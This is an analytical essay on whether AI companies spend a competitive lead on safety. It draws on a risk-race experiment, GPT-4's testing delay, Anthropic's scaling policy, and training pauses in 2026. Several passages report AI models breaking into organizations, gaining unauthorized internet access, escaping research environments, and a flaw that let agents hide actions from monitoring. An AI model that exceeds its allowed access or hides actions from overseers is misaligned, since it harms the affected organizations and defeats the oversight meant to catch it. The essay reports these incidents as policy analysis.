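Players also earned a point or two each round, with more for choosing Unsafe. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the group. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60 percent. Two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe tie and earn 27 on average. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the race with a setback risk below 7 percent, and earns 103 points on average. Each player therefore has a reason to take slightly more risk than the other.

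The main analysis covered 338 players, who chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time from the second round on. The share was 64 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent in each of the groups with maximums of 60 and 90 percent. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that players would be more cautious at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference.

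The opponent's last move mattered most. If a player who has just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe half the time after the opponent also chose Safe, the estimates imply that the same player would choose Unsafe 65 percent of the time after the opponent chose Unsafe.

Position in the race mattered less. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who would choose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when level would choose it about 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind.

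This is weak evidence that leaders are more careful. The effect of position barely passes the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.048) and misses it if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. If the leader had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead show slightly more Unsafe play at larger leads. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

Under the rules, a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, and a lead of one full step required two extra Unsafe choices. So the leaders were the players who had taken more risks, whereas an AI company can also lead because it has better researchers or more chips.

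The stakes were small too, with a bonus of at most £5 for the whole session, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. No player could use a lead to make the technology safer, because Safe development was simply slower. The game suggests that people readily match a rival's risks, but it doesn't include a leading AI company's decision about whether to spend its lead on safety.

### GPT-4 and the shorter tests that followed

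OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said it had spent more than six months in between making the model safer. GPT-4 then stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for almost a year, so those months were probably about a third of OpenAI's lead.

However, OpenAI kept competing while it delayed GPT-4. It launched ChatGPT with a weaker model in November 2022, and that launch did much to start the commercial race. OpenAI then released GPT-4 even though forecasters it had consulted thought that waiting another six months would slow the race, according to the safety document published with the model.

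By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Some testers had less than a week to check o3 for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

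Leads had shrunk to weeks or a few months by then, so the change fits the idea that a shorter lead leaves less time for safety work. But OpenAI also had far more customers than in 2022 and was releasing models more often, which could explain the change too.

### What Anthropic promises to do with a lead

Anthropic has put in writing that its caution depends on its lead. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy on catastrophic risk committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment applied regardless of how far ahead Anthropic was, and the company dropped it in February 2026.

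Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, has a separate rule for when the company is in the lead. The rule applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

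If all competitors at or near that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures and to delay until it can. If even one competitor lacks them, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the rules don't cover.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the change points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't make similar ones, but accepts that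 Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

The rule resembles the prediction in *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. But the rule probably would not have required any delay in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were weeks to about four months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. In November, Anthropic said only that it might soon meet its definition of dramatically faster progress. It also hasn't defined a "significant" lead, so it would decide for itself when its lead was too short to justify waiting.

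### Pauses and delays in 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back some of their work during the year.

| Company and start | What it held back | What continued | Duration | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Release of Mythos | Internal use | About 4 months | No reported incident |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Attack on Hugging Face and signs of Astra's hacking ability |
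| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Other development | Several weeks | Break-ins at three organizations |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests | 11 days | A model's unauthorized internet access |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Frontier training, from October 1 | No end date announced | Unauthorized behavior in internal tests |
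| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Small-scale research and product updates | At least 6 weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on some tasks, including ones that let them execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It kept its largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

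OpenAI told reporters that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This claim had some basis. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* mentions early evidence that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability OpenAI calls critical. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra six days later.

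Anthropic's pause in August also followed real harm. The company had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says the company had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

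OpenAI's September pause was broader but shorter. A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet, so the company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and move between systems, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

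The public learned of the restart three weeks later. By then, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

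OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause, after its own researchers raised concerns. That decision is different because test results were enough to stop a release before any reported harm outside the company. But a company can keep using a model it doesn't release, including for research on its successor.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's latest delay is the closest any company has come to spending a lead voluntarily. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

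WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Six weeks is 44 percent of the 96 days that a leading model has typically stayed ahead of other companies' models, and 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to twelve months over China.

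The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress, since it can keep improving models it has already pretrained. It released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. But it has paused the general release of newer frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model, which could slow its research directly.

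Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). These staff are revising training data and environments to improve alignment, and strengthening protection against model theft. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

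Another measure reserves time for safety after each major advance. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. It can still use the model for alignment and security research if it considers the model safe enough for internal use.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would apply for about 15 percent of the year. A 90-day wait would keep each model out of capability research until its successor was almost ready. Either rule would slow capability research less than a full stop of the same length, because researchers could continue with older models.

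Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of the whole announcement. Outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The company's October 26 stock market filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed safety measures as a risk to revenue. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic postponed something.

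### Whether competitors gained

Public scores are too imprecise to show how much progress developers lost during the short pauses. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, 11 days of progress equal 0.4 points, two weeks 0.5 and six weeks 1.6, but the score of a single new model can easily be off by three points.

Astra narrowly took first place in early September despite OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pause, but its public models had trailed Anthropic's in August, so it may have paused while behind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the September pause, too soon for the pause to have helped.

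The four-month delay of Mythos is more likely to have helped a competitor. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of it. OpenAI's models held first place on Epoch's public index throughout those months. Anthropic may have lost customers and revenue, but it could still use Mythos in its own research, so its capability lead may not have shrunk as much.

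Any gain from Anthropic's November delay will show only when its next model comes out. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz mentions no matching delay. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although index funds also had to buy the stock.

### Caution, or repairs after an accident

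On a favorable reading, AI companies slow down when they can see a danger. OpenAI delayed its largest training run and said the delay greatly hurt its research. In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, but nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for a rival to do the same.

On a less favorable reading, companies pause training for a few weeks, and only after their systems have done harm. All three training pauses in August and September followed a break-in or an escape. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, or 7 percent of a year, and some training continued during the first. The company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

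The less favorable reading fits the training pauses better, with Anthropic's November delay as the main exception. Companies have delayed releases for months without an accident, as with GPT-4 and Mythos, but have paused training only for weeks. Delaying a release can prevent misuse by customers, but it does less to reduce the risk from a misaligned system that the company already uses to build the next one.

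Much of the time also went into security. Fixing a research environment that a model can escape from is necessary, and better protection against theft helps a leader keep its lead, but neither shows whether a model has hidden goals. A scheming system might cause no visible incident until it was too late, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for months because of an ambiguous test result. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that it would act on test results, though the decision only delayed a release.

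For people who think safety takes years, even the best case offers little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal.

### Why these cases can't show that a lead causes caution

Six decisions by two companies within ten months are too few to separate the effect of a lead from everything else that changed. Neither company was more than a few months ahead in 2026, so we can't compare their behavior with that of a company two years ahead. GPT-4 is the only example of a large lead, and OpenAI couldn't have known at the time how long it would last.

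The leader also tends to have the most dangerous systems. If it stops more often than its followers, it may be reacting to what its models can do and might have stopped just as soon with a rival one week behind. Google and Meta, which trailed by four to six months in August, also disclosed break-ins by their models during 2026. Comparing how all four companies responded to similar incidents would be more informative, though they differ in size, products and dependence on investors.

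Caution can also make a company's lead look shorter than it is. A company that holds back its best model for four months looks less advanced in public rankings. This could hide a real tendency of leaders to be more cautious.

The decisions weren't independent either. Both companies faced the same public alarm after the summer's incidents, and Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI had paused twice. Like the volunteers in the experiment, each may have been responding to its rival's last move. Finally, outsiders mostly hear about delays companies choose to announce. If a leader considers a pause and decides against it, there is usually no public record of how large it thought its lead was.
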